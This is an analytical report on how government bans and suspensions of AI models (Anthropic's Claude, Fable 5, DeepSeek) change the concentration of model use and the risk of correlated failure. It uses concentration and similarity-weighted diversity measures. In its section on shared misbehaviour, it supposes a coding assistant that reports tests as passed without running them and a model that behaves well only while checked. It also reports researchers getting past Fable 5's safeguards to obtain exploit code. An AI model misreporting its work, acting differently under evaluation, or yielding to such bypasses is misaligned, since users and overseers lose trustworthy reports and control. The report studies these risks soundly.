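# Policy shocks, fewer AI models in use, and the risk of correlated failure

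## The argument in four steps, and the terms it uses

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for all users and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July.

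A policy shock is a sudden act of government that changes which AI models a group of users may use or can obtain. People who lose one model usually move to another. If many of them move to the same one or the same few, the result would be a monoculture, in which many users or decision makers depend on the same model or component. A single flaw in that model or component can then harm them all at once.

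The word "monoculture" comes from farming. Irish farmers in the 1840s planted one variety of potato, and a single rot destroyed the crop; Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, contrasts them with growers in South America, who had hundreds of varieties. In a milder case in 1970, almost all hybrid corn in the United States carried one trait that breeders had spread through their seed lines during the 1960s, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*, and a previously unknown race of fungus attacked plants with that trait. The country lost about 16% of its corn. The epidemic lasted only one year, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* treats it as bad luck with a useful technology, a problem that public researchers quickly fixed.

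The idea reached computer security in 2003, when Dan Geer and co-authors, including Schneier, warned about the dominance of Microsoft's software. A few years later, the US Air Force set out to create a software monoculture by requiring all new desktop machines to run virtually the same versions of an operating system and a set of applications. Birman and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop of experts who examined the plan. The experts concluded that uniformity protects against attacks on badly configured machines, because specialists can lock down one configuration properly, but amplifies attacks on flaws in the software itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, later applied the idea to algorithms that screen job and loan applicants, and showed that sharing an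 algorithm can do harm even when no shock occurs. Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the general case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find that several common objections fail, and they warn against condemning monoculture based on a quick analogy with crops.

### Models, and how people reach them

A provider is the company that develops a model and usually sells access to it. The most expensive step in development is pre-training, in which the provider feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay.

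Adapting a base model costs much less. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a chosen set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images, to improve it in that field. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have managed this with as few as 1,000 examples. Versions that come from one base model share a lineage. They may also share its faults. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable defects of a large model can pass unnoticed to every student distilled from it. Many products with different names can therefore come from only a few models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

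Most providers of leading models keep the model's parameters, or weights, private. Customers' software sends requests and receives answers over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The same model may be sold in several places. Anthropic, for example, offers *Claude Fable 5.2* on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm that buys it from two of them as a precaution still depends on one model and on Anthropic's ability to keep supplying it.

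Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's continuing permission. A government can forbid people to use such a model, but an order to its developer doesn't affect copies already on users' machines. Open-weight models are therefore an obvious option for users who want protection from policy shocks, although they are less capable than the best closed models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the capability.

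Finally, a routing service forwards each user request to one of several models, based on price, speed, subject or which model is working. Providers also do this internally. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A router makes the loss of a model less disruptive because its customers don't have to change anything. But it also selects the replacement for all of them, so many firms may end up using the same fallback without having chosen it.

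### What counts as a policy shock

Models become unavailable or unattractive for several reasons unrelated to government. A technical outage is unintended, the provider and its customers both want the model back, and the same model normally returns. When a provider retires a model, it picks the date, can give notice, and usually offers its own successor, so many customers stay with the company. A price change leaves the model on sale. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text) for Fable 5.2 and $10 for Fable 5.1, and customers may respond to the difference or ignore it.

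In a policy shock, unlike all of these, neither the provider nor the user makes the decision, and neither can reverse it. There may be no warning. The June directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and gave no specifics of the security concern behind it. These differences limit what we can learn about one kind of event from another. An outage of a few hours shows how badly people miss a model, but it is poor evidence of what they would settle on if the law kept them from using it for a year.

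Policy shocks take four main forms. A ban forbids a country's people, or some group of them, to use or sell a model. Under a procurement exclusion, the government stops buying a model and may require its contractors to stop as well, but everyone else can still use it. An export control restricts which foreigners may receive a model, sometimes including those living inside the country. It can work through a licence requirement, such as the one the Commerce Department dropped in June after Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A general licence or approval rule keeps every model from users until an authority has cleared it. Such a rule is a shock when it takes effect, or when the authority refuses a model that people already rely on, and after that it becomes a lasting condition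 of the market.

A policy shock can affect more people than the order names. The June directive named foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access to the models because the provider could not tell the two groups apart.

### Losing a model, sharing its errors, sharing its misbehaviour

Discussions of AI dependence often run together three harms that call for different remedies.

Loss of service means that the model is no longer available. Four days after the June order, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration spreading across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. This harm is obvious, and the remedy is a spare, meaning any other model that can do the work.

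Shared error means that the model is running and is wrong for everyone who relies on it. It can go unnoticed for years. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study in which Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined nine commercial systems, three each for text, images and speech, from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The study used 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, some people got a wrong result from every available system. The systems also succeeded or failed together more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. When one company improved its model, the gains went largely to people whom the other systems already served correctly, so a company watching its own error rate would have seen only progress. A spare model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Security holes count as shared error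 too, since a hole is an error that an attacker can trigger at will, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others.

Shared misbehaviour means that the model acts against its users wherever they have put it to work. It comes from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, a coding assistant might report tests as passed without running them, in every firm that has installed it. Unlike a system that makes ordinary errors, such as a faulty speech recogniser, a misaligned model may behave well while people are checking it. The Singapore Consensus asks for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it and may hide its misalignment.

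A policy shock produces the first of these harms directly. It can only make the other two more likely, by moving people into situations where they are more exposed to them. The number of customers a suspension inconveniences therefore does not measure the danger from shared flaws.

### The four premises

The argument that policy shocks raise the risk of correlated failure has four premises:

1. Policy shocks leave users on fewer models.
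2. Users on fewer models fail together more often.
3. Failing together does more harm than the same failures spread out.
4. Misalignment can be such a shared flaw.

The first three steps are enough to support the conclusion for ordinary errors and security holes. The fourth extends it to models that work against their users. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that policy shocks have a drawback, which a government may have good reason to accept. If the government removes the dangerous model, users may suffer fewer failures in total, even though more of them happen at the same time.

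Whether policy shocks leave users on fewer models depends on where displaced users go. The claim would be false if they spread out over many alternatives, or if they returned as soon as the government lifted the restriction. Shocks could even have the opposite effect, because removing the most popular model may leave use more evenly spread across the remaining ones than before, and a lasting exclusion may draw in new suppliers who would not otherwise have challenged the incumbent.

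The claim that using fewer models leads to more shared failure faces two opposite objections. The first is that different models already fail alike, so their number hardly matters. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found two highly capable models from different companies more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company, and concluded that adding providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failure. The simulation leaves out much of what real markets contain, but if the finding holds there, a policy shock adds little to the danger because most of it already existed. The second objection is that copies of the same model do not all fail together. Schneier points out that the Storm worm infected somewhere between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, because machines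 with the same software had different firewalls, updates and settings. Firms that use the same AI model also surround it with different instructions, filters and tools, though how much protection this gives still has to be measured.

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. Correlation can leave the total number of failures unchanged. Suppose that 100 hospitals each use a model that fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about one hospital is affected on a typical day, and its neighbours can take some of its patients. If all 100 depend on the same model, they all fail on the same day and no hospital can help another. The hospitals lose the same number of working days either way, so clustered failures are worse only if damage grows faster than the number of hospitals affected. This extra harm to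 a whole sector, beyond the sum of the separate losses, is called systemic risk. The premise that clustered failures are worse would be false where losses simply add up, or where clustering brings a benefit that outweighs the extra damage. For example, Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome traces back to one algorithm. Schneier similarly argues that a single operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert staff.

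For misalignment, the premise would fail if bad behaviour came mainly from how each customer sets a model up, through its instructions, tools and further training. Copies of one model would then misbehave at different times and in different ways, and misbehaviour at a bank would be weak evidence of misbehaviour at a hospital using the same model. The premise would also lose most of its force if providers reliably caught misbehaviour among their first few customers and corrected the model for the rest. Access through an API makes that possible, since a provider can change or withdraw a model for all its users within hours, as Anthropic did in June under orders. No one can do this for open-weight copies, which are also the hardest for a policy shock to reach.

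## How to count the models in use, and what removing one does

Checking whether policy shocks leave users on fewer models requires a count that accounts for how much each model is used. If one model handles 99% of the work and nine others share the remaining 1%, a list of the models in use has ten entries, even though nearly all the work depends on one model.

The concentration index, H, takes account of how much people use each model. Write each model's share of use as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

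H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Competition authorities use the same sum, H, to judge mergers. If each user relies on one model, H is the chance that two users picked at random rely on the same one. H is 1 when everybody uses one model and 0.1 when ten models have equal shares. The effective number of models is 1/H, which is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

The same calculation works for providers. If four providers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of use, the squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Dividing 1 by 0.30 gives about 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal providers.

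Ecologists apply this index to species, often reporting it as 1 − H. If the number of equally common species falls from ten to five, the effective number also falls from 10 to 5, but 1 − H falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, so a reader could easily miss the loss. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that indices of this kind do not measure diversity until they are converted to effective numbers.

### The effect of a ban

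Suppose that a government removes a provider with share s, and that its users spread over the other providers in proportion to the shares those already have. The term s² drops out of the sum. Every remaining share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so every remaining square grows by the square of that factor. The new index is

H′ = (H − s²) / (1 − s)²

Losing s² pulls the index down and the division pushes it up. The new index is higher than the old one when H − s² > H(1 − s)². Multiplying out the right-hand side and cancelling H leaves H(2s − s²) > s², and dividing by s gives the condition

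H > s / (2 − s)

In the four-provider market, banning the provider with 30% gives a concentration of (0.30 − 0.09)/0.49, or about 0.43, and the effective number falls from 3.3 to 2.3. Banning the leader would lower it slightly less, to 2.6, because that also removes the largest source of concentration.

Now suppose one provider has 80% of the market and ten others have 2% each. H is 0.644, so the effective number is about 1.6. H is below the threshold s/(2 − s), which is 0.667, so banning the leader makes the market less concentrated. The ban leaves ten equal providers, so the effective number rises to 10 even though there is one fewer provider.

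Under this condition, removing a provider whose share is smaller than H always concentrates the market, because s/(2 − s) is never larger than s. Banning a provider with a share larger than H diversifies the market only if the remaining providers have an effective number above 2/s − 1. For a provider with half the market, the rest must be equivalent to more than three equal rivals.

### June 2026 on one gateway

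All of this assumes that we know the shares, and nobody knows them for AI as a whole. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists that assumption among the weaknesses of the family of measures that includes 1/H. We only have data from particular routing services, such as AI Gateway, which is run by the software company Vercel.

Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) draws on more than 200,000 teams of developers whose applications and agents send requests through the gateway. The data leave out people who chat with an assistant in its own app, firms that buy directly from a provider, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Vercel also values all usage at list prices, ignoring any discounts.

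Anthropic had 61% of these customers' spending in June 2026 but only 32% of their tokens, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Google had 24% of tokens, the Chinese company DeepSeek 22.6% and OpenAI 10.3%. Those four shares give an H of about 0.22, or an effective number of 4.5 providers, and the small providers that make up the remaining 11% barely change it. OpenAI had the second-highest published share of spending, 16.1%, and the four largest American labs together had 95%, which leaves about 18% for the other two labs. However that 18% was split, H for spending was between 0.41 and 0.43, and the effective number was 2.3 or 2.4.

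By the removal formula, a hypothetical ban on Anthropic in that month would make the market more concentrated when measured by tokens but less concentrated when measured by spending. By tokens, H would rise from 0.22 to 0.26 and the effective number would drop from 4.5 to 3.9. By spending, H would fall to between 0.28 and 0.39, and the effective number would rise to between 2.6 and 3.6.

The better measure is the one that more closely tracks the harm a failure would do, which neither tokens nor dollars record directly. Vercel argues that spending comes closer, because customers pay more per token where mistakes do more harm, but its own figures make this doubtful. Back-office agents, which handle a company's internal administration, accounted for 15% of tokens and 6% of spending in April, then 5% of tokens and 14% of spending in June. Their share of spending relative to their share of tokens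 rose about sevenfold in two months, and the cost of an invoice error can't have changed that much.

It is safer to look at critical tasks separately. In April, Vercel found that Anthropic had 87% of back-office spending and 71% of back-office tokens, so the effective number of providers for that work was at most 1.3 by spending and just under 2 by tokens. In consumer applications Anthropic had only 7% of tokens, and Google led with 28%.

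Counting users gives a different result again. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) shows which model each team used most between mid-August and mid-November. A model listed as Jev led with 12.2% of teams, and no other reached 7%. The nine published shares imply an effective number of models between 22 and 31. There is less variety than that range suggests, because five of the nine models are versions of Claude, and together they were the main model for 24% of teams.

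The shares also change quickly without any ban. By tokens, the effective number of providers on the gateway rose from about 4 in April to 4.5 in June and a little over 5 in July, mostly because DeepSeek grew from almost nothing while Google shrank. This rise is larger than the drop that banning Anthropic would have caused in June, so a comparison of shares before and after a policy shock means little unless it allows for the trend. The June figures are also out of date. Open-weight models had 29% of tokens then. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that they had 56% in August, though only 14% of spending, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports more than 70% of tokens by October.

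### What counts as one model

So far the count has mostly been by provider. Counting each version as a separate model gives much higher and sometimes misleading numbers. In April 2026 the gateway's customers were partway through moving from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, so the Opus family looked more diverse than it would once they had finished. Such moves are common. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that most of the gateway's traffic runs on models less than two months old. Counting by base model avoids some of the problem, since it treats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one, but outsiders often can't tell which versions share a lineage.

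One could also count the companies that run models for customers. Vercel ranks these hosts separately from the labs that create the models. In its May 2026 ranking, Google appeared twice, once for each of its two services, and Amazon's Bedrock came eighth. A firm that buys Claude through three clouds looks diversified by this count, but it gains only some protection against an outage at one of them.

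A market that looks varied when counted by company can look like a monoculture when counted by country. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) notes that the five most used models on OpenRouter, another routing service, were all Chinese in July 2026. They came from at least four companies, including Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, but a single government order against Chinese models could remove all five. On Vercel's gateway in June, four American labs received 95% of spending, which gives an effective number of countries of about 1.1.

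The right unit to count is whatever the hazard would hit all at once. This is usually the country for an export ban, the host for a data-centre failure, and the base model for a fault from pre-training.

### Where the displaced users go

Displaced users may not spread out in proportion to existing shares, as the removal formula assumed. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), customers first decide what quality a task requires and then compare prices among models of that quality, so DeepSeek and Opus "were never competing". A firm that lost Opus would probably look for a similar model, and there may be only one or two.

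If everyone who loses a provider with share s moves to one substitute with share t, then (s + t)² replaces s² and t² in the sum, so H always rises, by 2st. In the four-provider market, if all the users of the 30% provider move to the leader, the effective number falls from 3.3 to 1.9, compared with 2.3 under proportional spread. The difference is far larger in the market with one provider at 80%. If its users all pick the same small rival, the effective number falls from 1.6 to 1.5 instead of rising to 10, as it does under proportional spread.

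If they all go to one new entrant, H doesn't change, because one provider has replaced another. If they split among several new entrants, H falls.

Users may also stay with the same provider. The June order removed Fable 5 but not Anthropic's older models. In the four days between its release and suspension, Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. If all of Fable 5's traffic had moved to Opus 4.8, the effective number of models between the two would have fallen from 1.4 to 1, while the count by provider would have stayed the same.

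An index can also stay stable while the teams using each model change. When Fable 5 came back in July, its daily volume on the gateway returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before.

A market can become more diverse while one part of it becomes more concentrated. In a hypothetical market, provider A has 60% of use and B, C, D and E have 10% each, which gives an effective number of 2.5. One ministry accounts for a tenth of the market and splits its work equally between A and B. The government then bars the ministry from using A, and B is the only other provider with the necessary security approval. A's share of the market falls to 55% and B's rises to 15%, so the market's effective number rises to 2.8, while the ministry's own falls from 2 to 1. Someone who tracked only the market-wide number would see an improvement and miss that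 a flaw in B could now stop the entire ministry.

An average across all of Vercel's customers is a poor guide to how exposed a small customer is. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that teams sending more than ten million requests a month use an average of 35 models regularly, while most of the applications with the least traffic run on a single model.

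### Counting near-copies as little more than one

H treats any two models as either the same or completely different, which is why the choice of unit matters so much. Ecologists have the same trouble with species. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complain that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different animals. Their solution gives each pair of species i and j a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). With shares pᵢ, the version that corresponds to 1/H is

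D = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each species with itself. The sum is the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. If all different species have similarity 0, only the squares remain and D equals 1/H.

Two models with half the market each have an effective number of 2 by the ordinary count. If their similarity is 0.9, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.225 = 0.95, and the effective number D is 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

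Accounting for similarity largely solves the problem of versions. Leinster and Cobbold consider three unrelated species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If biologists reclassify the largest as two equal species, the ordinary effective number rises from 2.2 to 3.6, although nothing in nature has changed. The number rises only to 2.3 when the measure includes a similarity of 0.9 between the two new species. An AI provider that moves half its customers to a slightly revised model would have the same small effect.

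Accounting for similarity can also change whether a ban lowers or raises the effective number of models. In the earlier market, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, suppose that the two largest providers sell models with a similarity of 0.9 and that no other two models have anything in common. The effective number then starts at only 1.9. Banning the 30% provider, with its users spreading proportionally, raises it to 2.3, because the near-identical pair had 70% of the market and the remaining model of the two has 57%. The ordinary count, which ignores similarity, fell from 3.3 to 2.3.

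Ignoring similarity can make a market look more diverse than it is, but never less, so 1/H is an upper limit on its diversity. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the Leinster–Cobbold measure to the places that appear in AI output, states this inequality backwards.

To use the measure on AI models, researchers would need each model's share and a similarity for every pair. Shares are available for at least one service. Vercel's *AI Gateway Leaderboards* (2026) describes free daily data on models and labs going back to October 2025. Similarities are harder to get, because someone would have to run the models on the same cases and record how often they fail together, and the twenty most used models make 190 pairs. An easier option is to guess the similarities from family trees. Leinster and Cobbold did this for butterflies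 in an Ecuadorian rainforest, giving species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, a figure they admit is arbitrary. The canopy had looked at least as diverse as the undergrowth, but after this adjustment the undergrowth looked more diverse on most versions of the measure, because most of the canopy's butterflies belonged to one genus.

Leinster and Cobbold argue that diversity depends on which characteristics matter, which is a reply to the objection that a number based on chosen similarities is too subjective to guide policy. Strains of the malaria parasite, for example, look nearly identical across the whole genome but can differ in the small part that determines how the immune system recognises them, so a researcher interested in immunity should compare only that part. Similarly, two AI models might give the same answers to almost every ordinary question and still fall for different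 attacks. They would count as nearly one model for the risk of shared factual errors and nearly two for the risk of a shared security hole, so each kind of failure needs its own table of similarities.

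## Where users went when models were banned or suspended

Governments have now taken models away from large groups of users several times, but the records of where those users went are uneven. The longest exclusion took place mainly on classified networks, where nobody publishes usage shares. The best-documented case is a suspension of less than three weeks, and most of what we know about it comes from services for developers.

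### The US exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic had a contract dispute over how Claude could be used. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms of use that applied to the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over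 his department.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, gave the security reasoning in a memo dated 2 March, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

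Civilian agencies had almost no time to prepare. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole government, removed Anthropic from those contracts and from USAi, its platform for supplying AI models to agencies. On 2 March the health department was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

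The Pentagon could move more slowly because its copies of Claude didn't depend on Anthropic's servers. After handing over a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove the copies.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had used two different statutes, and it won one and lost the other. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order and one of the designations on 26 March, and the GSA put Anthropic back on its lists. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to switch to other providers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she permanently blocked that designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished a critic and that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that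 she also ruled against eight civilian agencies that had stopped using Claude, including the Treasury and the State Department.

On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. The designation rests on a 2018 procurement security law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. But civilian agencies can buy Claude again, and contractors can use it in their other business.

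The Pentagon replaced Claude with several models. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, records that by 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That month, Michael said the move was about two-thirds complete and had caused minimal disruption. By September the department expected to have all classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

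These facts neither support nor refute the premise that policy shocks leave users on fewer models. Anthropic says it was the first company to put a leading model on classified US networks, in June 2024. If Claude was still used for nearly all the work there in February, and three rivals now share that work equally, the effective number of providers has risen from about 1 to 3. If most of the work has gone to one rival, the number has barely changed. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows which is closer to the truth. The Pentagon could also have added the new suppliers and kept Claude, for an effective number of up to 4. Compared with that option, excluding Claude reduced diversity, even if the Pentagon now uses more models than before.

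Outside government, people moved towards Anthropic after it was excluded. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after the order, and some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Businesses also kept buying from Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service notes that the company's annualised revenue was $14 billion in mid-February and had passed $47 billion by late May. We can't tell how much of this growth, if any, came from the dispute, but it is far larger than the value of the two-year Pentagon agreement Anthropic lost, which was at most $200 million. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude, while others waited to see how the conflict would end.

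When one customer bans a supplier, spending in the rest of the market can become more concentrated even as that customer diversifies. Anthropic already received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway, so any sympathy it gained would have made spending there more concentrated, while the Pentagon was spreading its own work over new suppliers.

The exclusion was also less complete than the president suggested. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by April, according to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

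### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department issued the June order for a different stated reason, national security, after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. When it ran the same exploit task on other models, all of them succeeded, including two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, users who left Fable 5 moved to models with the same capability that had concerned the government.

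Users had an easy alternative, because Anthropic kept all its other models running. Few could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days. Even after its return, it accounted for a small part of Anthropic's business. Ramp, which issues payment cards to companies, estimates AI model use from the bills of 70,000 of them. Tunguz, a venture investor who writes about the industry, reports from Ramp's data that a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens these companies used and 11% of what they paid Anthropic. In July, 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models went to the older Opus 4.8, more than to any other model, according to Ramp figures that the software developer Willison published.

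The most detailed record of the following weeks comes from OpenRouter, the routing service on which Chinese models held the top five places in July. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article about the suspension, gives the weekly shares of eight providers, counted in prompt tokens (the text that users send to a model). The concentration index H and the effective number of providers follow from those shares:

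| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Z.ai (GLM models) | H | Effective number of providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 28.9% | 0% | 0.180 | 5.5 |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 24.5% | 0% | 0.173 | 5.8 |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 0.152 | 6.6 |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 0.138 | 7.2 |

Use became less concentrated during the month, the opposite of what the premise predicts, but the suspension explains little of the change. DeepSeek's loss of share accounts for about five-sixths of the fall in H, and most of that loss came between the first week and the second, when the order had been in force for only three days. Anthropic's lower share accounts for about an eighth.

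*Quantitative Analysis* reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by 3.1 percentage points, and that most of this went to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That drop is measured from the week Fable 5 came out, when Anthropic's share was unusually high. Measured from the week before the launch, it was only 1.5 points. Anthropic's traffic still grew over the month, from about 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 5.6 trillion, because total OpenRouter traffic grew by a third.

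The timing also suggests that developers were responding more to a new product than to the order. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the suspension. In the days between, traffic to the previous version, GLM-5.1, fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion, and it was still below its usual level on the Monday after the order. It should have risen if developers had been looking for a replacement for Fable 5. GLM-5.1's traffic then jumped to 231 billion tokens on the day of the announcement and 345 billion the day after, before collapsing within two more days as GLM-5.2 took over. Either developers tried the old model while they waited for the new one, or their software selected it automatically.

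The combined share of Chinese companies on OpenRouter hardly changed in June, going from 67% in the first week to 66% in the last, although news reports described China rushing into a gap that Washington had created. GLM-5.2's growth mostly coincided with declines in other Chinese models, so the market stayed about as concentrated by country as before.

The share figures have two gaps. *Quantitative Analysis* lists GLM at zero for early June, although its daily traffic figures put GLM-5.1 at nearly 2% of the total. GLM therefore gained about 5 points during the month, rather than the article's 6.7. The eight providers' shares add up to 99.8% in the first week but 95.2% in the last, so the article leaves out some other providers. Neither gap changes the index much. Adding GLM's missing share leaves the first week's effective number at about 5.5, and treating everything missing from the last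 week as one company would lower that week's figure from 7.2 to 7.1.

A larger problem is that OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since they are mostly developers who care a lot about price. According to Tunguz, six models carried 80% of OpenRouter's volume in one week in August, at an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. Such price-conscious customers were unlikely to have depended on the suspended model. They were also already moving to open-weight models. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) shows that the share of OpenRouter's tokens held by companies with closed models fell from 60% in March to 40% by mid-June.

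OpenRouter publishes its own provider shares by number of requests, and for the week of 19 October they give an H of about 0.16, or 6.1 effective providers. Shares by requests and shares by tokens can differ widely in the same week, because a provider whose customers send a few very long prompts has a large share of tokens and a small share of requests. The October figure is therefore not a sign that the market had become more concentrated since June.

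Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while Vercel reports that OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Customers with expensive work may therefore have turned to OpenAI, Anthropic's largest American rival, while those looking for lower prices tried GLM-5.2, whose customer numbers on the gateway grew much faster than its token use. The monthly figures can't confirm this, because June includes eleven days before the order and Anthropic's share had been about as low in April.

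The suspension may have had some effect after it ended. On 12 July Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users because of the uncertainty around Fable 5, but he was discussing whether Anthropic would keep the model in its subscription plans. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay for it separately. These terms added to the uncertainty that the government had started.

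### DeepSeek in government offices, and ChatGPT in Italy

In July 2026, the US government also ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, though it did not publish the order until October. The order covers products built with DeepSeek's technology as well as the company's own services. This makes it harder to follow than the order against Anthropic, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and a software supplier can sell an adapted copy under another name. An agency has to find out which base model each supplier uses before it knows what to remove.

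The order therefore applies to a model lineage, and its effect on diversity depends on what the agencies find. An agency with three AI products might discover that two of them run on DeepSeek, which means it was less diversified than it believed. Replacing one of the two with an unrelated model would increase its diversity. But if both suppliers rebuild on the American model that runs the third product, the agency will depend on one model instead of two.

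Earlier, in 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds, and South Korea stopped new downloads of the app for about two months over privacy. None of these orders applied to private copies of the weights, and developers elsewhere have kept using the models. In the week of 19 October 2026, DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests on OpenRouter, more than any other company, and its requests were up 16% on the previous week. Civil servants probably account for very little of that traffic, so it doesn't indicate what the agencies now use.

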